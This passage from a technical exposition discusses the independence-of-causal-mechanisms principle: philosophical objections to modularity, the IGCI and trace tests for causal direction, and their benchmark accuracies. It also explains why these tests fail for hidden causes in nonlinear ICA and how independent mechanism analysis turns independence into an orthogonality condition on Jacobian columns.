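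Hausman defends the principle by arguing that the causes people usually mention are incomplete. A full list would include helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and two effects of the same lever will not share all of these. For instance, the bolt affects the rack but not the circuit. Cartwright objects that the bolt is part of what makes the object this kind of toaster, so it explains why the causal laws hold and is not a cause operating under them. Disturbances don't support the defence either, because they often destroy the link between cause and effect, while modularity requires something that adjusts the effect by a chosen amount.

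Cartwright adds that the claim that all causal systems are modular seems to rule out a bomb that nobody can defuse, or a device inside a sealed vacuum that no one can open without disturbing every part at once. Anyone who accepts the claim must either call such devices impossible or deny that one of their parts causes another to move.

Experimenters also don't need to be able to change each cause separately. Suppose turning a knob raises X by 2 units, and each unit of X raises Y by an unknown amount c. The knob also raises Y by 3 units along another route. If Y goes up by 13 in total, then 2c + 3 = 13 and c is 5. The experimenter needs to know how much the knob raises Y by the other route, but that amount doesn't have to be zero. Medical trials work like this. Giving patients a drug also raises their hopes, and researchers account for that by giving the control group a placebo that raises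 hopes equally.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceded gaps in their argument and rebuilt it. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they argued that violations of the causal Markov condition would conflict with the widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, called their proof invalid. On Cartwright's reading, its premise is only that a relation that passes a certain test is causal, which is weaker than the claim that causes can always be used to manipulate their effects.

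The toaster is a weaker counterexample to the ICM principle than to the view that Cartwright attacks. A user can detach the rack, which replaces the law for the rack and leaves the law for the circuit unchanged. Cartwright sets this kind of modularity aside in the 2001 paper, but sees no reason why it should hold everywhere. The sealed device is a better counterexample to separate change because no one can reach its parts. One can reply that someone could in principle have built it differently, but that is little help to a researcher who hopes to find data in which only one mechanism has changed.

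The claim about information also fails for both machines. Cartwright points out that the positions of the toaster's sensor and trip plate and the way its rack is bolted are highly correlated, because they all come from one design.

### Adding the designer to the graph

Defenders of the principle can accept all these examples and draw a larger graph. If two mechanisms share information, whatever connects them belongs in the graph as a further cause. The toaster's designer becomes a common cause of its parts. In the heated room, the installer measured the walls and the heater before setting the controller, so an arrow runs from the room's mechanism to the controller's.

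The causal diagram is slightly different for selection. Mutations may change the strengths of the two pumps independently, but the strengths match in the animals we observe because animals with mismatched pumps did not survive. Survival is then a common effect of the two strengths, and looking only at survivors makes the strengths dependent. In the next generation, the surviving parents are a common cause of both strengths.

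This reply saves the general postulate that objects share algorithmic information only if they are causally connected. It is less useful to someone who has a table of temperatures but no record of the installer. They would have to know that nothing has coordinated the mechanisms before using their independence to find the causal direction. The postulate also risks becoming irrefutable, because whenever a critic finds two dependent mechanisms, a defender can suggest a common origin that nobody has observed. The postulate can be tested only where there are separate grounds for ruling out such an origin.

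### Independence as a definition

Another way to protect the principle is to make it part of the definition of causal structure. *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) does this to avoid circularity. An intervention on X is an action that affects other variables only through X, so recognising one requires already knowing some causal structure. The paper starts instead from a set of elementary actions. Relative to that set, X causes Y if the set contains actions of exactly two kinds: those that change P(X) and preserve P(Y | X), and those that change P(Y | X) and preserve P(X).

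In one illustration, a child releases a ball at position X on a track, and two light barriers further down measure its speed Y. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes only P(X), while moving the light barriers changes only P(Y | X). Changing P(Y) while preserving P(X | Y) would require changing both the child's behaviour and the barriers, and tuning one change to the other.

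On this account, the causal direction can depend on circumstances. When rabbits in a hutch have plenty of food, adding rabbits changes the total eaten but not the amount per rabbit, while giving them an appetiser changes both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits changes the amount per rabbit but not the total, while adding food changes both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

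With three or more variables, the results get stranger. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use balls in an urn, but bank accounts behave in the same way. Suppose that income and spending go through a current account, and that the owner moves money between the current account and a savings account, and between the savings account and a fixed deposit. Write C, S and D for the changes in the three balances. The elementary actions then give

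$$D := N_D, \qquad S := -D + N_S, \qquad C := -S - D + N_C.$$

Moving one euro from savings to the deposit does not change the current account, because in the equations the deposit's direct effect on the current account, −1, cancels its effect through savings, +1. If income and spending went through the deposit instead, all the arrows would reverse, including the one between the current account and savings. Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this contradicts the spirit of modularity, which holds that a change at one end of a chain should not affect the other mechanisms.

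If "X causes Y" is defined to mean that elementary actions change one of the two distributions at a time, then causal mechanisms change separately by definition, and finding that they do is not an empirical discovery. The factual question becomes which actions are elementary, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave the general answer outside their framework. The definition also guarantees only that the mechanisms can change separately, not that they share no information. The heated room satisfies it because the owner can insulate the walls or reset the controller, yet the two mechanisms share information.

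Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, treats independence as an ordinary empirical feature that many systems have but nothing guarantees. The principle can then be evidence about a system, but it can also be false of that system. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward (2026), in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, accept that causal methods may therefore mislead wherever the features that support them are missing.

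### Initial states and the arrow of time

Physics offers a reason to expect independence in at least some systems. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics and causal inference*, postulate that the initial state s of a system is algorithmically independent of the mechanism that acts on it, provided that the preparation of s involved no knowledge of that mechanism. Following a proposal by Charles Bennett, they identify the entropy of an exact microscopic state with its Kolmogorov complexity. If the dynamical law D is reversible, so that every state has one successor and one predecessor, then

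$$K(s) \stackrel{+}{=} K(s \mid D^*) \stackrel{+}{=} K(D(s) \mid D^*) \stackrel{+}{\leq} K(D(s)).$$

The equality on the left is the postulate that knowing the law does not help to describe the initial state. The middle equality holds because anyone who knows the law can compute either state from the other. The inequality holds because extra information never makes the shortest description longer. Together, these relations imply that entropy cannot fall by more than a constant.

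For example, suppose particles fill a rectangular block in the corner of a grid of 32 by 32 cells. The block's two side lengths describe this state in about 10 bits. Once the particles have scattered, describing their positions can take hundreds of bits. The scattered particles would gather in the corner again only if their starting arrangement were fitted to the law of motion.

The arrow of time comes from applying the postulate to initial states, not from the law, which is reversible. The inverse law is reversible too, and someone who assumed that final states were independent of it would derive an arrow pointing the other way.

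Janzing and colleagues extend the argument to many copies of a system, each with its own environment. If the initial states are algorithmically independent of the law and the environments taken together, then the distribution of the initial state (the cause) is independent of the conditional distribution of the final state (the effect) given the initial state. This connects the two-variable form of the ICM principle to the increase in entropy, one of the best-confirmed regularities in physics. The connection supports the principle only indirectly, because the older, narrower assumption that systems start in simple states also implies that entropy increases. The support is also limited to causes that nothing has fitted to the mechanism, so it does not extend to the salinity of an estuary and the slugs that evolved there.

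## How is the principle tested, and why do the tests fail when the causes are hidden?

Algorithmic independence is uncomputable, so practical tests of the ICM principle each check for one kind of match between a cause and its mechanism. The two tests closest to representation learning treat the effect as a function of the cause, as ICA treats the observations as a function of the factors. Both need data on the cause as well as the effect.

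### Comparing density with slope

Suppose a cause C determines its effect E through an increasing function f that maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. In a physical example from Janzing and colleagues, a particle crosses a line at height C on its way to an uneven wall, bounces off at a slightly different angle and crosses the line again at height E. The shape of the wall determines f. Whoever fires the particles usually knows nothing about the wall, so the distribution p(c) should contain no information about f.

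Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, built a test on this idea and called it information-geometric causal inference (IGCI). It rests on the postulate that, at least approximately,

$$\int_0^1 \log f'(c)\,p(c)\,dc = \int_0^1 \log f'(c)\,dc.$$

The left-hand side is the mean of log f′ under the cause's distribution, and the right-hand side is its mean under the uniform distribution. The left side minus the right is the covariance of the cause's density and the log slope when c is drawn uniformly from the interval. If it is positive, the cause tends to take values where f is steep.

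Take f(c) = c², whose slope is 2c. With natural logarithms, the right-hand side is

$$\int_0^1 \log(2c)\,dc = \log 2 - 1 \approx -0.307.$$

If the cause is uniform, the left-hand side is the same integral and the difference is 0. If the cause has the density p(c) = 2c, the left-hand side becomes

$$\int_0^1 2c\,\log(2c)\,dc = \log 2 - \tfrac12 \approx 0.193,$$

and the difference is exactly 0.5. Here the density equals the slope at every point, so squaring spreads the crowded values out by just the right amount and E is perfectly uniform. That is a non-generic coincidence of the same kind as the Beuchet chair.

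The test gives a causal direction because data that pass it from cause to effect usually fail it from effect to cause. If C is uniform and E = C², then E has the density 1/(2√e), which is also the slope of the inverse function √e. The flatness of f near 0 makes small values of E common and also makes the inverse steep there. The backward difference is again 0.5. In general, if the postulate holds exactly from C to E, the backward difference is positive unless f is linear.

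The average slope of f over the interval is 1, so the average of the slope's logarithm can't be above 0. If the postulate holds, the logarithm's mean under the cause's distribution can't be above 0 either. The rule is therefore to choose C → E if that mean is negative and E → C if it is positive, which is equivalent to choosing the less evenly spread variable as the effect. This gives the right answer when the cause is uniform (mean −0.307) and the wrong one when its density is 2c (mean +0.193).

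*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014) explains that the postulate uses the logarithm of the slope because irregularities then add up. The irregularity of a distribution is its relative entropy with respect to the uniform distribution, and the irregularity of f is that of the distribution f produces from a uniform input. Under the postulate, the irregularity of the effect is that of the cause plus that of the function. In the example with a uniform cause, this is 0 + 0.307 = 0.307. If the cause has density 2c, the sum is 0.193 + 0.307 = 0.5, but the effect is uniform and has irregularity 0 because the two irregularities cancel.

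Daniušis and colleagues call the justification of the postulate "the most delicate part" of their theory, and in their simulations the rule's accuracy depended on both the cause's distribution and the function. With a uniform cause and no noise, the rule was right in every run for c², c³ and the corresponding roots. With a bell-shaped cause centred on 1, where c² and c³ are steepest, it was wrong in every run. With a more irregular function, assembled from five random S-curves, it was right in at least 85% of runs for each of the five cause distributions they tried. When the cause's density and the function's slope both have many peaks, the peaks are unlikely to all coincide.

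### Comparing directions in a linear system

The slope of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the comparison above always gives 0 and cannot decide anything. Janzing, Hoyer and Schölkopf (2009), in *Telling cause from effect based on high-dimensional observations*, proposed the trace method for linear systems in which cause and effect each have many components. Without noise, the model is **e** = **Ac**. Write **Σ** for the covariance matrix of the cause and τ for the normalised trace, the average of a matrix's diagonal entries. The test checks whether

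$$\tau(\mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{A}^\top) = \tau(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top)\,\tau(\boldsymbol{\Sigma}).$$

The left-hand side is the average variance of the effect's components. The right-hand side is the average factor by which **A** amplifies variance, multiplied by the average variance of the cause's components.

For example, suppose the cause has two components with variances 4 and 1, and **A** triples the first and leaves the second unchanged. Then τ(**Σ**) is 2.5 and τ(**AA**ᵀ) is 5, so the effect should have an average variance of 12.5. But its components have variances 36 and 1, which average 18.5, because **A** amplifies the direction in which the cause already varies most. If **A** instead rotates the cause by 45 degrees before stretching it, the average is exactly 12.5.

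In two dimensions, other rotations give values from 6.5 to 18.5, so a failed test means little. In many dimensions, almost every rotation gives a value close to the product. This is the main argument for the method, and *Testing Causality for High Dimensional Data* (2023) proves bounds on how likely a large deviation is. *Group invariance principles for causal generative models* (2017) puts the test in a general form, which compares the observed value with its average over all rotations. The number of samples matters less than one might expect. In the experiments in *Testing whether linear equations are causal* (2012), the method worked best with half as many samples as dimensions.

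As with IGCI, the backward test fails if the forward one holds exactly. In the example with the 45-degree rotation, the effect has an average variance of 12.5 and the inverse matrix has an average amplification of 5/9. The cause should then have an average variance of about 6.9, but it has 2.5. The backward prediction is too large by the factor

$$\tau(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top)\,\tau\bigl((\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top)^{-1}\bigr) = 5 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 2.8.$$

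This factor is the average of some positive numbers times the average of their reciprocals. It exceeds 1 unless the numbers are all equal, which happens only if **A** stretches every direction by the same amount.

### Predicting causes and predicting effects

The principle also has a consequence for semi-supervised learning, in which a learner has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution p(x), but the learner needs the conditional p(y | x), so they help only if p(x) contains information about p(y | x). von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, credit Schölkopf and co-workers with linking this condition to causal direction in 2012. The ICM principle implies that p(x) contains no such information if the input causes the target ("causal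 learning"), but p(x) may contain some if the input is an effect of the target ("anticausal learning").

The earlier mixture of two bell curves is an anticausal case. A coin determines whether a number falls near 1 or near 5, and the task is to guess the coin from the number. Unlabelled numbers are enough to find the two humps and place the boundary at 3, and then one labelled number from each hump is enough to tell which hump is heads. Predicting a city's temperature from its altitude is a causal case. A longer list of altitudes without temperatures shows where people build cities, but not how temperature falls with height.

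Extra altitudes show which altitudes are common, which helps to estimate a predictor's average error, but they don't help to learn the mechanism. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for Bayesian models and finds that additional samples of the cause can even slow learning.

Many real tasks involve predicting from both causes and effects. A doctor may predict a disease from risk factors, which are causes, and from symptoms, which are effects. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, the useful information in unlabelled records is then in how the symptoms depend on the risk factors. In the extreme case, if a symptom were a noisy copy of the disease, unlabelled records would be nearly as informative as labelled ones.

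Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report that a meta-analysis of published semi-supervised benchmarks agreed with the prediction, and that similar results exist for language processing. In anticausal tasks, where the inputs are effects, unlabelled inputs can help only if the learner correctly assumes some link between p(x) and p(y | x), for instance that points in the same cluster share a label. If that assumption is wrong, the extra data can make predictions worse. The principle is therefore compatible with unlabelled data failing to help in an anticausal task, and only a reliable benefit in causal tasks would count against it.

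### Accuracy on real cause-effect pairs

Researchers usually compare methods for finding causal direction on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of pairs of variables whose causal direction comes from expert knowledge. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The collection has grown to 108 pairs, and *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes it as the only widely accepted real data set for the task.

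The first results for IGCI were good. Daniušis and colleagues used it to identify the causal direction correctly in 78% of 51 pairs. They also applied it to water levels at 22 cities on the Rhine, where upstream levels influence downstream ones, and it was right for 189 of 231 pairs of cities.

Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, then tested many variants on 100 pairs from 37 data sets, and the advantage shrank. With the uniform reference, adding a little noise to the data reduced the original versions to chance accuracy. One of the best variants used only the ratio of each variable's standard deviation to its range, which has little to do with how the cause relates to the mechanism. They concluded that the better-than-chance results of some variants remain "somewhat of a mystery". A rival method, which looks for the direction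 in which the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, did about as well or better, at 63% accuracy, give or take 10 points. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) later applied two versions of a test based on the same kind of model to 98 pairs and reported accuracies of 54.1% and 66.3%.

Published accuracies are hard to compare because researchers use different subsets of pairs and different rules for undecided cases. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) therefore reran several methods without tuning and forced a decision on every pair. SLOPE, which compares the description lengths of regressions in the two directions, had a published accuracy of 82.4%, excluding pairs on which it abstained. With forced decisions, its accuracy fell to 77.2%.

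*Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) and *FoundCause* (2026), which introduces a large pretrained model for causal discovery, also evaluate some of the same methods. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The accuracies from Stienstra and *FoundCause* are weighted so that several pairs from one data set don't dominate.

| Method | Stienstra | *Rate-Distortion MDL* | *FoundCause* |
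|---|---|---|---|
| IGCI, uniform reference | 66.1 | – | – |
| IGCI, Gaussian reference | 54.5 | – | – |
| IGCI, reference not stated | – | 60.9 | – |
| RECI (smaller regression error) | 70.7 | 70.5 | 63.7 |
| SLOPE | 77.2 | 73.3 | – |
| SLOPPY (a later relative of SLOPE) | – | 72.6 | 69.8 |
| The paper's own method | 74.7 | 71.9 | 68.4 |

The two references in the table make the variables comparable, the uniform one by giving them the same range and the Gaussian one by giving them the same variance. Without weights, the *FoundCause* model's score rises from 68.4% to 76.5%, so weighting alone can affect a score more than the choice between leading methods. With only about 100 pairs, chance also affects the scores. Stienstra's own method, which runs the sorted data through an ordinary file compressor, scores 74.7%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 85%.

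These methods do better than guessing, but that is weak evidence for the ICM principle. A description-length method should compare the total description length in each direction, which is the cause's plus the mechanism's. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* finds that existing methods describe the cause so crudely that their decisions depend almost entirely on the mechanism. Using the cause's part alone, four of them scored between 49% and 56% on a measure where 50% is chance. The paper's own method describes the cause better, and both parts then predict the direction. But if the principle explained the successes, then whenever one part favored the wrong direction, the other should have favored the right one more strongly, and this did not happen.

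SLOPE's results on simulated data are another reason for caution. It was the most accurate method in two of the three evaluations, but it was right for only 7% to 28% of the pairs in five synthetic collections in the same paper. A method that could detect the independence of cause and mechanism in general should not do so much worse than guessing. In the Tübingen pairs, the cause is also discrete more often than the effect, so a method can score well by choosing the variable with fewer distinct values as the cause.

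### Two recipes for spurious solutions

All these tests use measurements of both variables. In ICA, the causes are latent factors, so a researcher can only test the factors that a candidate model proposes. Gresele and colleagues discuss two standard ways to construct candidates that fit the observations perfectly and have independent factors that are not the true ones.

The Darmois construction computes factors directly from the observations, one at a time. It begins with the rank of the first observation, the probability that $X_1$ is at most the value observed:

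$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1).$$

This number is uniform between 0 and 1, as the rank of any continuous variable is. The next factor is the rank of the second observation among cases with the same first observation:

$$y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

The second factor, $y_2$, is the rank of $x_2$ given $x_1$. It is uniform for every value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$ and therefore of $y_1$. Each later factor is likewise the rank of an observation given all the earlier ones, so the factors are all independent and uniform. Inverting the procedure gives a mixing function, $\mathbf{f}^D$, that maps the factors back to the observations. With two observations, $y_2$ is the noise value in the quantile construction that produced a structural equation in either direction.

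A small example shows how these factors differ from the true ones. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be their sum and difference, $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_1 - s_2$. Whenever the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

$$y_1 = \tfrac12 (s_1+s_2)^2, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_1}{s_1+s_2}.$$

The first recovered factor depends on the total of the two sources, and the second is the first source's share of that total. If $s_1$ stays at 0.2 while $s_2$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, then $y_1$ rises from 0.08 to 0.32 and $y_2$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Each factor depends on both sources, but the two factors are exactly independent over the whole distribution. Linear ICA would recover the true sources here, because the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian. If a method also allows nonlinear mixing, neither the fit nor independence favors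 the true sources over these factors.

The Darmois construction works for any smooth distribution of observations, even when the true factors are dependent. Starting with $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ usually gives a different solution.

The other recipe starts from factors that already fit and scrambles them without changing their joint distribution. It has five steps:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, which is uniform.
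2. Replace each rank by the value with the same rank in a standard Gaussian distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting vector by some angle.
4. Replace each coordinate by its rank again.
5. Turn each rank back into a value from the original distribution of that factor.

Write $\mathbf{F}_s$ for the function that computes the factors' ranks, Φ for the one that computes Gaussian ranks, and **R** for the rotation. The steps combine into the rotated-Gaussian map,

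$$\mathbf{a}^{\mathbf{R}} = \mathbf{F}_s^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ \mathbf{R} \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ \mathbf{F}_s,$$

where the function on the right acts first. As in the linear case, rotating independent standard Gaussian variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The other steps act on each factor separately. The scrambled factors therefore have the same distribution as the originals, and they are just as independent.

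For two uniform factors and a rotation by 45 degrees, the map leaves the point (0.5, 0.5) where it is and sends (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82), so changing only the first original factor changes both new ones. If a mixing function **f** fits the data, so does $\mathbf{f} \circ \mathbf{a}^{\mathbf{R}}$ with the same distribution of factors, because the map doesn't change the distribution of the inputs to **f**. Every angle gives another solution, and its factors are mixtures of the original ones unless the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

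In the linear theorem, rotations prevent the sources from being identified only if more than one source is Gaussian. A nonlinear model can transform any continuous sources into Gaussians, rotate them and transform them back, so limiting the number of Gaussian sources no longer rules out such rotations.

Both kinds of solution seem to conflict with the ICM principle. In a Darmois solution, the first observation depends on only one recovered factor, the second on at most two, and so on. In the other kind, the new mixing function contains $\mathbf{a}^{\mathbf{R}}$, and constructing $\mathbf{a}^{\mathbf{R}}$ requires knowing the distribution of the factors. One might expect a test of independence between the factors and the mixing function to reject both kinds.

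### Why the slope test accepts them

For several factors on the unit cube, IGCI uses the absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant in place of the slope. This number, written $|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{s})|$, is the factor by which **f** stretches small volumes around the point **s**. The difference that should be zero becomes

$$C_{\mathrm{IGCI}}(\mathbf{f},p) = \int \log|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{s})|\,p(\mathbf{s})\,d\mathbf{s} - \int \log|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{s})|\,d\mathbf{s}.$$

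Gresele and colleagues prove (Proposition 3.1) that this condition does not make nonlinear ICA identifiable. Even among models with $C_{\mathrm{IGCI}} = 0$, some fit the same data with factors that are mixtures of each other.

If the factors are uniform on the unit cube, their density p(**s**) is 1 everywhere, so the two integrals are identical and their difference is 0 for any mixing function that keeps them finite. The Darmois construction always produces uniform factors, so every Darmois solution with finite integrals passes the test. Applying the rotated-Gaussian map to the Darmois factors, with an angle of 45 degrees, gives a second solution that produces exactly the same observations. Its factors are also uniform, so it passes too. But they are mixtures of the Darmois factors, and no reordering or separate rescaling turns one set into the other. At least one of the two solutions must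 therefore have the wrong factors, even though $C_{\mathrm{IGCI}}$ is 0 for both.

In the squaring example, the true model E = C² failed by 0.5 when C had density 2c. If C is hidden, a researcher can describe the same data with the uniform factor U = C² and the mechanism E = U, which reduces the difference to 0. With a single factor, this relabelling is one of the harmless ambiguities of nonlinear ICA. But it makes the test result depend on how the researcher labels the hidden cause, and the researcher can always choose labels that make the cause uniform. When C is a measurement, such as the height at which a particle crosses a line, the researcher cannot relabel it this way.

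The test can also favour the wrong model. The true factors on their natural scales may fail it, as C did, while a Darmois solution for the same observations passes. Rescaling every true factor to its rank would make the true model pass too, but then the test could not be used to distinguish the two models.

### Why whitening makes the trace test equally empty

The trace method compares **A** with the covariance matrix of the cause, and this comparison is trivial in linear ICA. ICA cannot determine the scale of the sources, so researchers set every variance to 1, and independent sources are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix **Σ** is then the identity matrix **I**. Since τ(**I**) = 1, the condition becomes

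$$\tau(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top) = \tau(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top),$$

which every matrix satisfies.

Wrong candidates pass the test for the same reason. The proof of the linear theorem began by whitening the observations, a linear step that gives them covariance **I** and requires only their original covariance matrix. Rotating the whitened data leaves the covariance at **I**, so a candidate that uses the rotated data as its sources passes at any angle. For the two microphones from the first section, τ(**AA**ᵀ) is 9. Replacing **A** by **AR**, where **R** is a rotation, changes the proposed voices but not **AA**ᵀ, so both sides of the equation are still 9.

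The consequences are less serious in linear ICA than in nonlinear ICA. Whitening makes the components of the data uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and most rotations leave them dependent. Gresele and colleagues describe whitening as solving half the problem. With 10 sources, it reduces the unknowns from 100 to 45, which are the angles of a rotation. If at most one source is Gaussian, requiring independence determines those angles, so linear ICA does not need the trace test. In nonlinear ICA, the Darmois factors are already independent, so requiring independence cannot rule them out.

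The comparison between causal and anticausal learning can't be used when the causes are hidden, because it requires labelled examples and nobody has labels for the hidden factors. IGCI and the trace method both compare a mechanism with the distribution of its cause, and they work only if that distribution is informative. When the cause is hidden, a model can always choose factors whose distribution is uniform or white, and any mechanism looks independent of such a distribution. A useful constraint therefore has to compare parts of the mixing function with each other. Gresele and colleagues compare the influences of the individual factors, which are the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian, and require them to be orthogonal.

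## How does independence of influences become an orthogonality condition?

Gresele and colleagues motivate independent mechanism analysis (IMA) with the example of a cocktail party. In the usual reading of the ICM principle, the distribution of the voices should contain no information about the room's acoustics or the placement of the microphones. IMA applies the idea of independence within the recording process. Each column of the Jacobian describes how one speaker affects the recordings from their place in the room. IMA postulates that nobody has tuned the speakers' positions to the room, to the microphones or to each other, so knowing how one voice reaches the microphones should not help to predict how another does.

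A concert hall violates the postulate because its architect shapes the room around the stage so that the audience hears every singer about equally well from every seat. If each listener counts as a microphone, two singers have nearly parallel columns. A party also violates it if the first microphone picks up only the first speaker, the second only the first two, and so on. The Darmois construction produces mixing functions with this pattern.

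### One mechanism per speaker

IMA uses the word "mechanism" differently from the original principle, in which a mechanism produces one variable from its direct causes. At the party, the speakers cause the recordings, so the original principle would give one mechanism per microphone, such as $x_1 = 2s_1 + 3s_2$, corresponding to a row of the Jacobian. IMA has one mechanism per speaker, corresponding to a column. Gresele and colleagues acknowledge the change and appeal to philosophers who use the word for any process by which causes bring about effects.

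The rows of the mixing can change separately, and so can the columns, but under different interventions. Moving a microphone changes only one row but alters an entry in every column, while moving a speaker changes only one column but alters an entry in every row. Arguments for the original principle therefore do not automatically carry over to columns, and IMA needs a separate reason to think that the columns carry no information about each other.

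### From volumes to right angles

Write $\mathbf{j}_1,\dots,\mathbf{j}_n$ for the columns of the Jacobian. The formal version of the postulate is an equation that must hold at every value **s** of the sources:

$$\log|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}| = \log\|\mathbf{j}_1\| + \dots + \log\|\mathbf{j}_n\|.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the absolute determinant, which is the factor by which **f** stretches small volumes. The right side contains the logarithms of the column lengths. With two sources, the absolute determinant is the area of the parallelogram whose sides are the columns, and the product of the column lengths is the area of a rectangle with the same side lengths. The areas are equal only if the parallelogram is a rectangle.

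The general proof uses Hadamard's inequality. Build the n-dimensional version of the parallelogram one edge at a time. Let $h_i$ be the height of the tip of $\mathbf{j}_i$ above the space that the earlier columns span, with $h_1$ equal to the length of $\mathbf{j}_1$. Each new edge multiplies the volume by its height, and no height exceeds the length of its edge, so

$$|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}| = h_1 h_2 \cdots h_n \le \|\mathbf{j}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{j}_2\| \cdots \|\mathbf{j}_n\|.$$

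Since the Jacobian is invertible, every height is positive, so the two sides are equal only if each height equals the full length of its edge. This means each column is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The logarithmic equation therefore holds exactly when every pair of different columns has inner product zero. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) writes the condition directly as zero inner products and describes it as a way to formalise the ICM principle outside a causal context.

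### The IMA contrast

The gap between the two sides measures how far a mixing function is from satisfying the condition. At a single point it is the local IMA contrast,

$$c_{\mathrm{IMA}}(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{s}) = \log\|\mathbf{j}_1\| + \dots + \log\|\mathbf{j}_n\| - \log|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}|.$$

The contrast is never negative, by Hadamard's inequality, and it is zero only where the columns are orthogonal. For two columns at an angle θ, the lengths cancel and the contrast is −log|sin θ|. This follows from a decomposition that *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) uses to analyse training.

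Take the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), so that the first voice reaches only the first microphone and the second voice reaches both equally. The lengths are 1 and √2 and the determinant is 1. With natural logarithms, the contrast is log √2 ≈ 0.347, and the angle is 45 degrees. For the two microphones from the first section, with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), the angle is only about 27 degrees and the contrast is 0.805. If the second microphone exaggerates loud sounds, the contrast varies with the signals. It is still 0.805 near silence but falls to about 0.71 at $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 0$. (These are new calculations with the published formula.)

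Gresele and colleagues work out the case of polar coordinates, where the sources are a distance r and an angle θ, and the observations are the position $x = r\cos\theta$, $y = r\sin\theta$. The Jacobian is

$$\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -r\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & r\cos\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inner product of the columns is −r cos θ sin θ + r sin θ cos θ = 0. Their lengths are 1 and r, the determinant is r, and the contrast is log 1 + log r − log r = 0. Changing the distance moves the point along the radius, and changing the angle moves it at right angles to the radius, except at the centre, where the angle has no effect.

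The condition still allows a function to bend straight lines and to make one source's influence depend strongly on another source's value. Polar coordinates do both, since they map lines of constant distance to circles, and the effect of changing the angle grows with the distance. Functions that satisfy the condition are called orthogonal coordinate transformations. They need not be conformal maps, which preserve all angles locally and so need Jacobian columns of equal length. With polar coordinates at r = 2, for example, a direction halfway between the two source axes ends up about 63 degrees from the outward direction instead of 45.

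The global contrast $C_{\mathrm{IMA}}(\mathbf{f},p_{\mathbf{s}})$ is the average of the local contrast over the distribution of the sources. It is zero if the columns are orthogonal except on a set of probability zero. A violation that occurs only at rare source values adds little to the average.

The contrast is unaffected by the ambiguities that nonlinear ICA cannot resolve. Reordering the sources only reorders the columns. Replacing a source by an invertible function of itself multiplies its column by a number d at each point, which adds log|d| to both terms of the contrast, so their difference doesn't change. Information-geometric causal inference, an older test, lacks this invariance. Making the sources uniform always satisfies the older test and doesn't change the IMA contrast, so a model can pass both.

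Invariance is also the reason for using columns. Gresele and colleagues note that the same formula applied to rows would depend on the scale of the sources. A criterion for hidden sources cannot depend on that scale, because nobody can determine it. For the two microphones, the row version gives 0.701, but doubling the first column, which amounts to halving the first voice, changes the result to 0.947. The column version gives 0.805 in both cases.

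### One term per source

Gresele and colleagues also support the condition with an argument about interventions. Suppose every speaker has a volume knob, or more generally that an intervention replaces each source by some invertible function of itself. They measure its effect by the relative entropy between the distributions of the recordings before and after. The log density of the recordings is

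$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(s_i) - \log|\mathbf{J}_{\mathbf{f}}(\mathbf{s})|$$

for independent sources. If the columns are orthogonal, the last term splits too, and the density becomes a sum with one part per source:

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\log p_i(s_i) - \log\|\mathbf{j}_i\|\bigr].$$

The same happens to the density after the intervention. Subtracting one from the other and averaging gives the effect as a sum of one term per source. If the sources are independent, each term is an average relative entropy, so it cannot be negative and can therefore be interpreted as the effect of turning the corresponding speaker's knob.

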